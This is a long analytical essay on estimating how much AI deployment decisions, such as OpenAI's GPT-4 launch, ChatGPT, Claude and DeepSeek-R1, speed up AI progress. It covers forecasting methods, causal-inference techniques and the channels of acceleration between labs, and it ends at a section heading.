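# Estimating how much AI deployment decisions speed up AI progress

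## What an acceleration estimate is, and OpenAI's attempt before GPT-4

An acceleration estimate is a number, with its uncertainty, for how much a decision, or AI itself, speeds up AI progress. For example, a company might decide to release a new model to the public or to let its own researchers work with one. People concerned with AI safety want such numbers because faster progress leaves less time to learn how the next models behave and how to control them. A company could reasonably go ahead with a launch if it knew this would bring competitors' next models forward by a week, but bringing them forward by a year could be a reason not to.

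Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it tried to forecast this effect. Section 2.12 of the *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks and safety measures that accompanied the model, describes the attempt in three paragraphs and four footnotes. Almost everything publicly known about the attempt comes from that section.

### The GPT-4 exercise

OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for several dangers: racing between developers could lower safety standards, bad norms could spread, and powerful AI could arrive sooner. In the footnotes, OpenAI cited *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that models an AI race mathematically. It also quoted its 2018 Charter, which promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that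 project and help it.

OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict what the GPT-4 launch might do. It called them experts, and explained in a footnote that their expertise was in forecasting, as shown by their numerical record in forecasting competitions. There is a sensible case for this choice, since hardly anyone has long experience of how model launches affect rival laboratories when there have been so few. A good record at least shows that a person's probabilities have matched events on other subjects, but it is less clear whether that skill carries over to a question with so little history.

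The forecasters had to predict how changes to the deployment would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. The changes included the timing of the launch, the communication strategy and the method of commercialisation. The forecasters expected several changes to reduce acceleration, including holding GPT-4 back for a further six months and launching it more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor. OpenAI reported no result for commercialisation.

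OpenAI then qualified the advice about quiet launches, writing that recent deployments had taught it that a quiet strategy does little when the capabilities are new and easy to access. It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI released it as a research preview in November 2022 and it still became famous within weeks. OpenAI raised no comparable objection to the six-month delay and gave no reason for declining it. It wrote that acceleration risk was "one of the reasons" it had spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch, but the card does not connect those months to the forecasts, so a reader cannot tell whether the forecasts changed the release date.

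It is also unclear which launch date "a further six months" was counted from, because OpenAI did not say when the forecasters answered or what default launch date they had in mind. If they were thinking of March 2023, the alternative was a launch in September. If they answered the previous autumn, with an earlier launch in mind, OpenAI may have ended up taking some of the delay the forecasters were asked about.

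Alongside the forecasts, OpenAI studied GPT-4's effect on international stability. It concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. OpenAI also identified what it called a lengthy list of structural factors that can speed up AI development. The card lists four: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, unwritten know-how passed between scientists, and existing export control agreements. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it reached either result, and it doesn't rank the factors.

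### What OpenAI left unpublished

OpenAI ended the section by calling the approach "still experimental" and saying it was working on more reliable acceleration estimates. Outsiders cannot judge how experimental the approach was, because OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the wording of the questions, the indicators, the probabilities, the size of any predicted effect or the amount of disagreement. It also did not name the forecasters, though it thanked some forty outside testers by name elsewhere in the card. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it credited four members of its staff with "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker.

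These omissions make it impossible to score the forecasts. Scoring requires a question with a definite answer, a probability and an outcome. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70 percent chance that a competitor would match GPT-4 on a named test within a year of its launch. A year later, anyone could have compared that probability with the result, and after a few dozen such questions the forecaster's reliability would have been fairly clear. The published sentence gives only a direction, so it would be true even if a delay slowed AI progress by just a few hours.

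Even if OpenAI had published its forecasts in full, readers could have checked only those that assumed the March launch, because the longer delay never happened. That partial check would still have been useful, as public forecasts of AI progress from the same years show. *AI forecasting two years in* reviews public predictions of model scores on two benchmarks (standard tests), MATH and MMLU. In the first year, forecasters badly underestimated progress, and the actual scores landed far out in the upper tail of their predictions. Because the predictions were on record, everyone could see the error, and the reviewer, who had made the same mistake informally, registered his own forecasts for the next round. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* repeats the check with a later survey. OpenAI's forecasters may have done better or worse than the people in these exercises.

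The more reliable estimates do not appear to have followed, and the card's closing list of subjects for further research omits acceleration. Two of the four credited staff went on to related public work. Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, and her biography at Lawfare, a legal and security publication, mentions research on confidence-building measures, which rival states use to lower the risk of misreading each other. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. OpenAI's interest in the pace of the race has, if anything, grown. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's public appeals for a slowdown. Such appeals do not establish by how many months any particular launch speeds up AI progress.

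### The quantity and its uncertainty

What would a complete answer have looked like? It starts with a capability milestone, some level of ability that a model either has or lacks, such as doing the whole job of a software engineer. Let *T* be the date on which any developer first reaches it. The acceleration from releasing a model now, compared with releasing it later, is

Δ = E[*T* | release later] − E[*T* | release now]

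where E stands for the expected date, the average of the possible dates weighted by their probabilities. If Δ is two months, releasing now brings the milestone two months closer. If it is negative, releasing now pushes the milestone back. The formula works for any pair of decisions, including whether a company's own researchers may use the model, but there must be a pair. "How much does GPT-4 accelerate AI?" has no answer until someone names the alternative.

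One of the two dates is always counterfactual, meaning that it belongs to a world that does not happen. After GPT-4 launched in March 2023, people could see what competitors did next, but not what they would have done if OpenAI had not released the model until the autumn. The counterfactual date has to come from judgment, a model, or a comparison with similar cases.

In a made-up example, a forecaster thinks that if the company releases its model now, the milestone is equally likely to arrive in 24 or 36 months, so the expected wait is 30 months. If the company holds the model back for six months, she thinks the possible waits are 26 and 38 months, so the expected wait is 32 months. Her estimate of Δ is two months. She expects the six-month delay to postpone the milestone by only two months because she thinks most progress elsewhere would continue.

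Suppose we ask eight more people, and the nine estimates of Δ, in months, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is again 2, but with so few people it depends heavily on who happened to be asked. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 months. If we repeated the method with many new groups of nine, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the average of the whole pool of forecasters. With four times as many forecasters, 36, and the same spread of opinion, the interval would be about half as wide, roughly 1.4 to 2.6 months.

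The interval reflects only the chance involved in which forecasters were sampled. If they all share a mistaken idea of how laboratories respond to one another, asking more of them only narrows the range around the wrong number. The benchmark forecasts went wrong in this way, with a whole group erring in the same direction. All 36 opinions also concern a single launch, that of GPT-4, and adding forecasters would not change that.

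Milestones can also be years away, too late to help anyone who must decide this month. Forecasters therefore use indicators, which are measurable proxies for the pace of progress, such as the date a competitor ships a comparable model or the amount investors put into new laboratories. A poor choice of indicator can ruin an estimate before anyone makes a forecast. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found poor examples when it looked back at AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. One was the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. Some of the top machines didn't even contain the graphics chips that AI relies on. Another was the number of new preprints in a research field, which over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. OpenAI's indicators may have been much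 better. But even with a good indicator, forecasters must still estimate how a change in it relates to a change in the milestone's date. For example, a rival that ships three months early under pressure may have cut its testing short without discovering anything sooner.

Measuring acceleration by how many months a milestone shifts also leaves out much of what OpenAI meant by acceleration risk. A launch could weaken safety standards across the industry without changing when any milestone is reached, and Δ would then be zero.

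### Two routes from a decision to faster progress

A deployment decision can speed AI up through other organisations or through the company's own laboratory. OpenAI's exercise concerned the first of these. When a company releases a model to the public, competitors see what is possible and what customers will pay for, investors revise their bets, and governments begin to ask why their own country has nothing similar. The demand for rival products abroad that OpenAI predicted belongs here. (Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has since drawn up its own list of ways in which it may speed up others.)

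Internal deployment can speed up progress in a different way, because a company that gives a model to its own researchers and engineers may build the next model sooner, even if no one outside knows the first one exists. In 2023 this effect was limited. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had helped it build content filters faster, by sharpening the written rules and labelling training examples, and had helped format and copyedit the system card. In a separate section on the economy, OpenAI called it plausible that AI would speed up the development of better AI systems. As far as the published account shows, the forecasters considered only changes to the public launch.

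By 2026, OpenAI was using AI internally for much more than copyediting. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's figure that its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. This figure measures the amount of work done, and converting it into a pace of progress takes several more steps.

The difference between the routes matters most when a company uses a model but does not release it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. On the measure OpenAI's forecasters used, that would count as a very long delay, and so as a very large reduction in acceleration. Meanwhile,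 the company would be using the model every day to develop its successor, perhaps with computing power that would otherwise have gone to customers. An estimate that covers only the public launch could therefore show a reduction in acceleration when the decision had increased it.

Secrecy can also encourage firms to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can either race or hold to a slower common pace, with a lag *L* between what a firm achieves internally and what its rivals can observe. A firm that secretly abandons the slower pace gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rivals notice, where *g* is the slow pace as a fraction of full speed. If the lag is six months and the agreed pace is half of full speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. Rivals can then start racing too, but they do not recover those months. A longer lag therefore makes cheating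 more attractive, and firms that commit to revealing their progress before deployment can sustain the slower pace under a wider range of conditions. The model is stylised and its firms are more calculating than real ones, but it gives some reason to doubt that hiding a model prevents racing. GPT-4 had such a lag, since OpenAI had been refining the model and its launch plan from early August 2022, about seven months before the public saw it.

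### Why the size of the effect matters

The usual argument for worrying about races is that if being first is worth far more than being second, a company that spends longer on testing risks losing the prize, so it hurries because its competitors do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the outcome as a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, and none gains on the others by doing so. Like OpenAI's published forecasts, this argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The decision whether to hold a model back depends on the size, because doing so deprives users of the model's benefits and keeps researchers from finding its faults. Preventing a dangerous milestone from arriving three days sooner would hardly justify that.

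Two recent papers give some idea of how much a month might change the risk of catastrophe. Both borrow a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which AI development at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating programmers' work to surpassing the best human experts, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. In the same example, that probability falls to about 40 percent under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and measures its policies in months of delay to the milestone, the same unit as Δ. Each month of delay therefore lowers the risk by about three percentage points on average. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also works through a milder case, in which the regime lowers the risk from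 25 percent to 10 percent, or a little more than one point a month over the same 12 months. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real-world risk, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes explicit. If they were even roughly right, a launch with a Δ of two months would be a grave matter, and even a Δ of two days would not be trivial.

The division also assumes that losing any month reduces safety by the same amount, but in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* the amount varies greatly. Danger there rises steeply with capability, so three quarters of the accumulated hazard on the full-speed path comes after AI has covered half the distance to the final milestone. By the end, the hazard is so high that a month at that rate would carry about a 70 percent risk of catastrophe. Losing a month near the end of such a path would reduce safety far more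 than losing one at the beginning, so an estimate of Δ is of limited use to a company that does not know roughly where on the path it is.

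## How a public release speeds up other developers, and what would have happened anyway

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists four main ways the company may be speeding up its competitors, under the heading "Acceleration dynamics". Competitors can train on its models' outputs. They can also learn its methods through leaks or by studying its models. Its commercial success draws investment into the whole industry, and its orders for computing power lead suppliers to build more. Anthropic gives no figure for any of these channels and calls them "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze". An outsider could measure some trace of each one, but it would be hard to convert those measurements into months of acceleration.

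### The channels

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many thousands of prompts, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling its Claude models, but they can try once a model is public.

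The simplest indicator is the number of exchanges. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The news site CyberScoop gave the split as 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges is below one percent, but its share of the benefit could be larger, because a small set of well-chosen prompts may teach a model more than millions of repetitive ones. The count also leaves out any traffic Anthropic didn't detect.

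Anthropic has since adopted a stricter test, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog. Anthropic now counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts and training on them improves a model at coding, cyber-offence or biology. All three laboratories had collected many times that number of transcripts. To study the improvement, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its own traffic and measured how much its defences reduced the gains. These defences replace much of Claude's visible reasoning with shorter paraphrases, which leaves a copier less to learn from. They clearly reduced the gains on coding and cyber tests, but the biology results were mixed.

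This comes closer to a controlled experiment than anything else known about these channels, because Anthropic can train the same base model on different data and compare the results. It still doesn't show how many months copying Claude saves a laboratory, because one that couldn't copy Claude might copy a model from OpenAI, which has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or pay people to write training examples.

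Withholding a model prevents most distillation, but milder measures may not. A commentary at Lawfare describes a profitable grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models and, as a by-product, produces logs that can be used for distillation. According to the commentary, the US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, since abandoned, would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models. Unauthorized people can also gain access to a restricted model. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) considered distillation by far the most worrying use they could have made of it.

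A rival can also learn from a release without copying any outputs. When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning but announced that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that scores rose when the model spent longer thinking. DeepSeek showed a model of the same kind ten weeks later. The length of such a gap is the natural indicator of whether a rival used leaked or inferred methods, but it is hard to interpret. DeepSeek may have learned from o1 that the approach worked, or it may already have been working on the approach for a year. A shorter gap makes it more likely that the rival started before the release.

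Proof of demand works more slowly. When customers pay for a product, investors revise their estimates of what competing laboratories are worth, and the laboratories spend the new investment on staff and chips. The investment that follows a launch is easy to add up, but some of it may already have been planned. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, though the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks. ChatGPT may have increased the investment or brought it forward, but the announcement doesn't show by how much.

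Compute orders can speed up or slow down competitors. If Anthropic reserves several years' worth of chips, the manufacturer can borrow against the contract to build another production line, and competitors may eventually buy part of its output. Until that line opens, supply is more or less fixed, and competitors can't have the chips Anthropic has reserved. The usual indicator is the total capacity that suppliers build, but it responds years after an order and reflects all buyers at once, so nobody can use it to isolate one company's contribution, let alone that of one launch.

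thezvi adds competitive pressure as another channel, since people push harder when they are behind. He considers it clear that Anthropic's lead is having a large effect on OpenAI, but he offers no measurement. A rival's release dates would be the place to look for this effect, although a company can also ship sooner by testing less.

### Whether speeding up others does harm

Anthropic thinks it may be speeding up developers with weaker safeguards than its own, but writes that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk.

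Three of its reasons point towards more risk. Researchers would have less time with models capable enough to be worth studying but too weak to be very dangerous. Developers would get fewer rounds of practice with safety measures before they need them. And the rest of the world would have less time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI.

On the other side, Anthropic suggests that acceleration may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It may also raise the chance that developers build very advanced AI with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Finally, if very advanced AI arrives before chips are as plentiful as they could be, there will be less spare computing capacity for speeding it up further or concentrating power.

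These reasons apply better to some channels than to others. Speeding up everyone by the same amount doesn't change a democratic lead measured in months, and distillation by Chinese laboratories shrinks it. The hardware argument is for reaching advanced AI while chips are scarce, but Anthropic's chip orders, which are one of the channels, make chips more plentiful. So acceleration may be good through some channels and bad through others, and a single total in months would hide this. A month that a rival gains by copying Claude without its safeguards is probably worse than a month that the whole industry gains from a better training method, even if both bring a milestone forward by the same amount.

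The uncertainty does not seem to have affected Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic calls acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that risks are low, then judges that its development and deployment so far pass a cost-benefit test for society. Without even a rough range for the acceleration, readers can't tell how large it would have to be to change that judgment.

According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers much the same channels as the first but admits more explicitly that other developers use Claude to build their own AI. The main addition is a subsection on distillation, with the definition and tests described above. Anthropic had said in February that it hoped to make progress on distillation in particular. Neither thezvi nor rud.is reports an estimate for the other channels or for the total.

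### The world without the release

To turn a rival's reaction into an estimate, we also need the counterfactual. Let *p* be the probability that a release moves a certain rival at all, and *a* the number of months by which it then brings the rival's next model forward. Let *b* be the number of months by which something else would have brought that model forward if the release had not happened. The expected effect of the release is

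*p* × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a release has a 30 percent chance of bringing a rival's model forward by four months. If nothing else would have sped up the rival, *b* is zero and the expected effect is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months. Now suppose a third company was going to launch something similar two months later, which would have provoked the same reaction. The rival would have started hurrying two months later and finished about two months later, so *b* is 2 and the expected effect falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 months. That is a maximum, because the rival might have made up some of the lost time by doing ordinary work in those two months. If the third company had only an even chance of launching, the expected effect would be halfway between 1.2 and 0.6, or at most 0.9 months.

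Nobody ever observes a speedup of 1.2 or 0.6 months, because in this example the rival either ships four months early or, seven times out of ten, doesn't react. The estimate also concerns the rival's next model, not the quantity defined earlier, which is the shift in the date on which anyone first reaches a milestone. That date moves only if the rival reaches the milestone first or its early model helps whoever does.

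The value of *b* is difficult to estimate. Competing laboratories hire from the same pool, read the same papers and buy the same chips, so they often work on the same idea at the same time, and outsiders find out only when one of them launches. A release also coincides with other events, such as a new generation of chips or a change in export rules, that would have altered rivals' plans anyway. Medical researchers handle this kind of problem by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but there is no untreated group here because every developer can read about a launch on the day it happens.

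### What an event study would need

Economists often estimate the effect of news with an event study. They predict how some quantity would have moved on an ordinary day, subtract that from the movement they observed around the announcement, and average the difference over many announcements. The method works well for share prices, which change every second and have a long record of ordinary days.

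Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang applied this method to ChatGPT in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023). They sorted American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After the launch, the more exposed companies earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than the less exposed ones. This shows that investors expected ChatGPT to affect profits, but not whether any laboratory built anything sooner because of it.

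To study that directly, an analyst would need to know when each rival had planned to ship before the release, and companies don't publish their plans. Even if all the plans leaked, the estimate would be imprecise, because schedules slip for many reasons unrelated to the release. Suppose those reasons make the gap between planned and actual dates vary with a standard deviation of four months. An estimated effect of 1.2 months, averaged over nine releases, would then have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.9 to 4.3 months, so the analyst couldn't tell whether releases speed rivals up or slow them down. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an effect of 1.2 months from zero, the analyst would need nearly 90 releases. An effect of 0.6 months would require about 350.

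Far fewer than 90 launches have taken the industry by surprise. GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Mythos Preview are clear examples, but further ones would be debatable. The launches are also not independent, since some were partly responses to earlier ones, so an average over nine linked events contains less information than the calculation assumes. Including minor launches would increase the number, but most of them gave other developers little to react to.

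### What a synthetic control would need

The synthetic control method is designed to estimate the effect of a single event. The analyst finds a weighted mix of unaffected cases that closely tracked the affected one before the event, and treats the gap between them afterwards as the effect. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2010) used it to study an anti-smoking programme that California's voters approved in 1988. Their "synthetic California" combined five other states, with Utah and Nevada weighted most heavily. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the analysis for each of 38 other states as if that state had adopted the programme. None showed an effect as unusual as California's. If the programme had been assigned to one of the 39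 states at random, the probability of picking the state with the most unusual effect would be 1 in 39.

Applying this method to an AI release would mean comparing developers instead of states. Suppose a launch speeds up one rival by three months and the developers in the comparison group by two. The estimated effect would be one month, and if the launch had sped up every developer by three months, it would be zero. The method therefore misses more of a release's effect when that effect is spread more widely across the industry.

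Developers in countries where a model isn't offered may still be affected by its release. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but the 24,000 fraudulent accounts belonged to developers there. There are also too few developers to compare. With only five in the comparison group, even the strongest possible result would have a 1 in 6 probability of occurring by chance, and reaching the customary threshold of 1 in 20 takes at least 19. Few companies train models at the frontier, and fewer have a long record on a common measure of capability.

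A less ambitious study could compare rivals that a release affects strongly with rivals that it affects weakly. For example, it could test whether laboratories that sell chatbots changed their plans more after ChatGPT's release than laboratories that don't. That would give some evidence about one way a release affects rivals, but it would miss the effect common to both groups, which may be most of the total.

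### Claude in 2022

Because formal methods are so weak, most of the evidence comes from accounts of particular launches. The earliest of the three considered here concerns Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude. Perrigo recounts in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* that Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people when it finished training the model in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew that a release could make the company well known, but he decided against it. He later explained, in remarks that NDTV reported, that "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots famous.

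If Anthropic had launched Claude in August 2022 and it had caught on as ChatGPT did, the AI boom would have started about four months earlier. Holding Claude back therefore delayed the boom by roughly four months at most, and the expected delay depends on the chance that Claude would have caught on. Meta released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, that August to little interest, and Anthropic was far less known than Meta. With a 30 percent chance, the expected delay would be a little over a month.

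A report carried by Inside Retail, citing four people familiar with the matter, makes the decision not to release Claude look even less effective. According to them, OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours about Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If this is right, hearing about Anthropic's unreleased model led OpenAI to launch as much as three and a half months earlier, even though customers had no access to Claude.

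I would not put much weight on the three and a half months.

March was one of several options, and sources recalling a rivalry years later may overstate the rival's role. The direction is still informative, because it shows that people would have known about Claude with or without a release.

### Reactions to ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the usual example of a release that started a race. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red". The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. But Google and Meta had both already built chatbots. Google had presented a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and Meta had released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT. Kowatek's *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI's ChatGPT* quotes Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made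 safe".

Rivals learned from ChatGPT mainly that the public wanted such a product. *Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. GPT-3 had already shown Google's leaders the capability, but they took up the idea only after ChatGPT became popular, more than two years later. This suggests that evidence of demand influenced Google more than evidence of capability did, though this is only one company and the account was given afterwards.

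If OpenAI would otherwise have released a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, Google would probably have reacted then. In that case, launching ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the reaction forward by about three and a half months at most, however strong that reaction was. Attributing the whole boom to ChatGPT requires a comparison with a world in which no one released a good chatbot for years.

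The reaction to ChatGPT's launch would have been hard to forecast. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, some of OpenAI's own employees doubted that the project would succeed. A careful forecaster that week might reasonably have put the probability of a large reaction at a few percent.

### Reactions to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with weights that anyone could download and a paper explaining the training method. A week later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. On 31 January, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a reasoning model available to free users as well.

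OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, but R1 probably did not speed up the launch. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, and Altman repeated on 17 January, three days before R1's release, that it was a couple of weeks away. An analyst who knew only the two release dates would have concluded that R1 had sped up the launch. On 6 February, OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 already did. This is more likely to have been a reaction to R1, but it did not obviously make OpenAI work faster.

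Share prices are no easier to interpret. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17 percent of its value, or nearly 600 billion dollars, on 27 January. An event study covering the usual day or two around R1's release would have missed the fall, because investors took a week to react. They seem to have feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon had announced larger spending plans for the year. One could argue from the share price that R1 slowed investment, or from the spending plans that it didn't, but Alphabet and Amazon had presumably drawn up most of their plans before anyone outside DeepSeek had used R1.

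The effect through published methods is more plausible. Other researchers began reproducing parts of R1's training within days, and they could build directly on its weights. But on the same day as R1's release, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained in a broadly similar way, and described its method. For the basic recipe, the "third company" in the earlier example was therefore level with DeepSeek rather than two months behind. Moonshot didn't release its weights, so R1 probably helped people who needed a model to download more than it helped laboratories that could train their own.

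### "Others would do it anyway"

People who defend safety-minded companies often argue that these companies' launches speed up AI progress very little, because competitors would soon do the same. If so, a company that stays out loses its influence while giving the world almost no extra time. Anthropic relies on something like this argument when it lists the benefits of remaining at the frontier, such as making safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt and advising governments with a model developer's authority. Amodei (2026) makes a more general version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that with many actors able to build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously".

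The argument has grown stronger since 2022 because more companies can now train models near the frontier. The reviewer on rud.is writes that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations, while models he considers equally capable, such as GLM 5.3, are freely available. When a substitute has already been released, *b* is close to *a*, and a launch can hardly speed anyone up by showing what is possible.

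But the number of capable rivals is partly a result of earlier releases. According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic has argued that progress Chinese laboratories owe to distillation can be mistaken for their own innovation. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, since it supports export controls on chips. If it is even partly right, though, a follower may stay three months behind the leader because the leader keeps releasing models, and we can't use the follower's progress as evidence of what would have happened without those releases.

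The 2022 episode raises a similar doubt about the argument that others would do it anyway. That argument assumes the others' timetable is fixed, but according to Telecomlive's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, OpenAI changed its timetable because of Anthropic. The report begins by suggesting that the boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

The delays from companies holding back individually can add up to much less than the delay from all of them holding back together. Suppose four companies could each set off a boom, and they will be ready to launch in months 0, 2, 3 and 12. If only the first holds back, the boom starts two months later. If only the second or only the third holds back, nothing changes. But if the first three all hold back, the boom starts a year later. So the argument that the boom would have happened soon anyway may be sound for a company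 deciding alone but a poor guide for an industry or a government, which can affect several launches at once.

Finally, the argument is about whether a company should build frontier models, not when it should release them. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release until it had stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking. In August 2026 it also had a more capable model, Model 2, which it reserved for internal use. Thezvi lists the fear of accelerating others among the possible reasons. A company in that position has already accepted that others will build powerful AI, but it still has to estimate what each further month of waiting would change.

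## Asking forecasters what a deployment choice would change

A company can ask people to estimate a counterfactual that nobody can observe, as OpenAI did before GPT-4. The usual method is to write pairs of questions that differ in one detail. Suppose a company could release a model in March or hold it until September. Each forecaster gives the probability that a competitor will match the model on a named test by the end of next year if the release comes in March, and then the probability if it comes in September. A forecaster who answers 60 percent and 50 percent thinks the earlier release raises the probability by ten percentage points. If forecasters instead give the expected date of a milestone, the difference between the two dates is an estimate of Δ in months. The organiser then averages the differences over the panel.

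Pairing has a real advantage. A forecaster who overrates competitors in general will make both answers too high, and the subtraction removes the error they share. Errors that affect only one answer remain. If the errors in the two answers have the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation of *r*, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of

*s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

With *s* at six months, that comes to 8.5 months if the errors are uncorrelated, 6 months if their correlation is 0.5, and 2.7 months if it is 0.9.

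So the difference between the two forecasts can have a smaller error in months than either forecast and still be much less reliable for its purpose. A forecast that a milestone is 30 months away is still useful if it is off by six months. But if the estimated effect of releasing early is one month and could easily be off by 2.7 months, the company can't tell from it whether releasing early speeds up AI progress.

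### Forecasts of effects that could be scored

Nobody has scored a forecast of what a model launch changed, but people have scored forecasts of other effects. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict each group's success rate before the results came in: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

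The median predictions were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, a gap of 15 points. The actual rates were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it, a gap of −1.4 points that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The panel overestimated the baseline by about 5 points and the effect by about 16. The trial was noisy, since roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it, but a 15-point effect would have been hard to miss.

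The subgroups' errors on the baseline differed from their errors on the effect. Virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent, which put their baseline 23 points too high, but they missed the effect by only 11 points because much of their error was shared by both answers and cancelled out. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent, which put them within two points of the baseline, but they still missed the effect by more than 9 points.

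*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers 100 research projects, with 53,298 forecasts and results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, although their average forecast did predict which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. If the same patterns hold for AI, a panel may overestimate the effects of a launch, and the company shouldn't give extra weight to the panel's most confident members.

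Language models now forecast the effects of interventions fairly well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, in units of the outcome's variance, against 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' stated uncertainty was about right, and they forecast better when the study's plan was longer.

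A company could put its launch questions to the same models, but the evidence for trusting their answers comes from a different kind of problem. Nearly all of Vivalt's studies were randomised trials, of which economists have run thousands, and each one eventually produced a result. There is no comparable literature on launches. The finding about longer plans suggests that human panels, too, would benefit from a detailed description of the model, the launch and the alternative.

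### Why a larger panel stops helping

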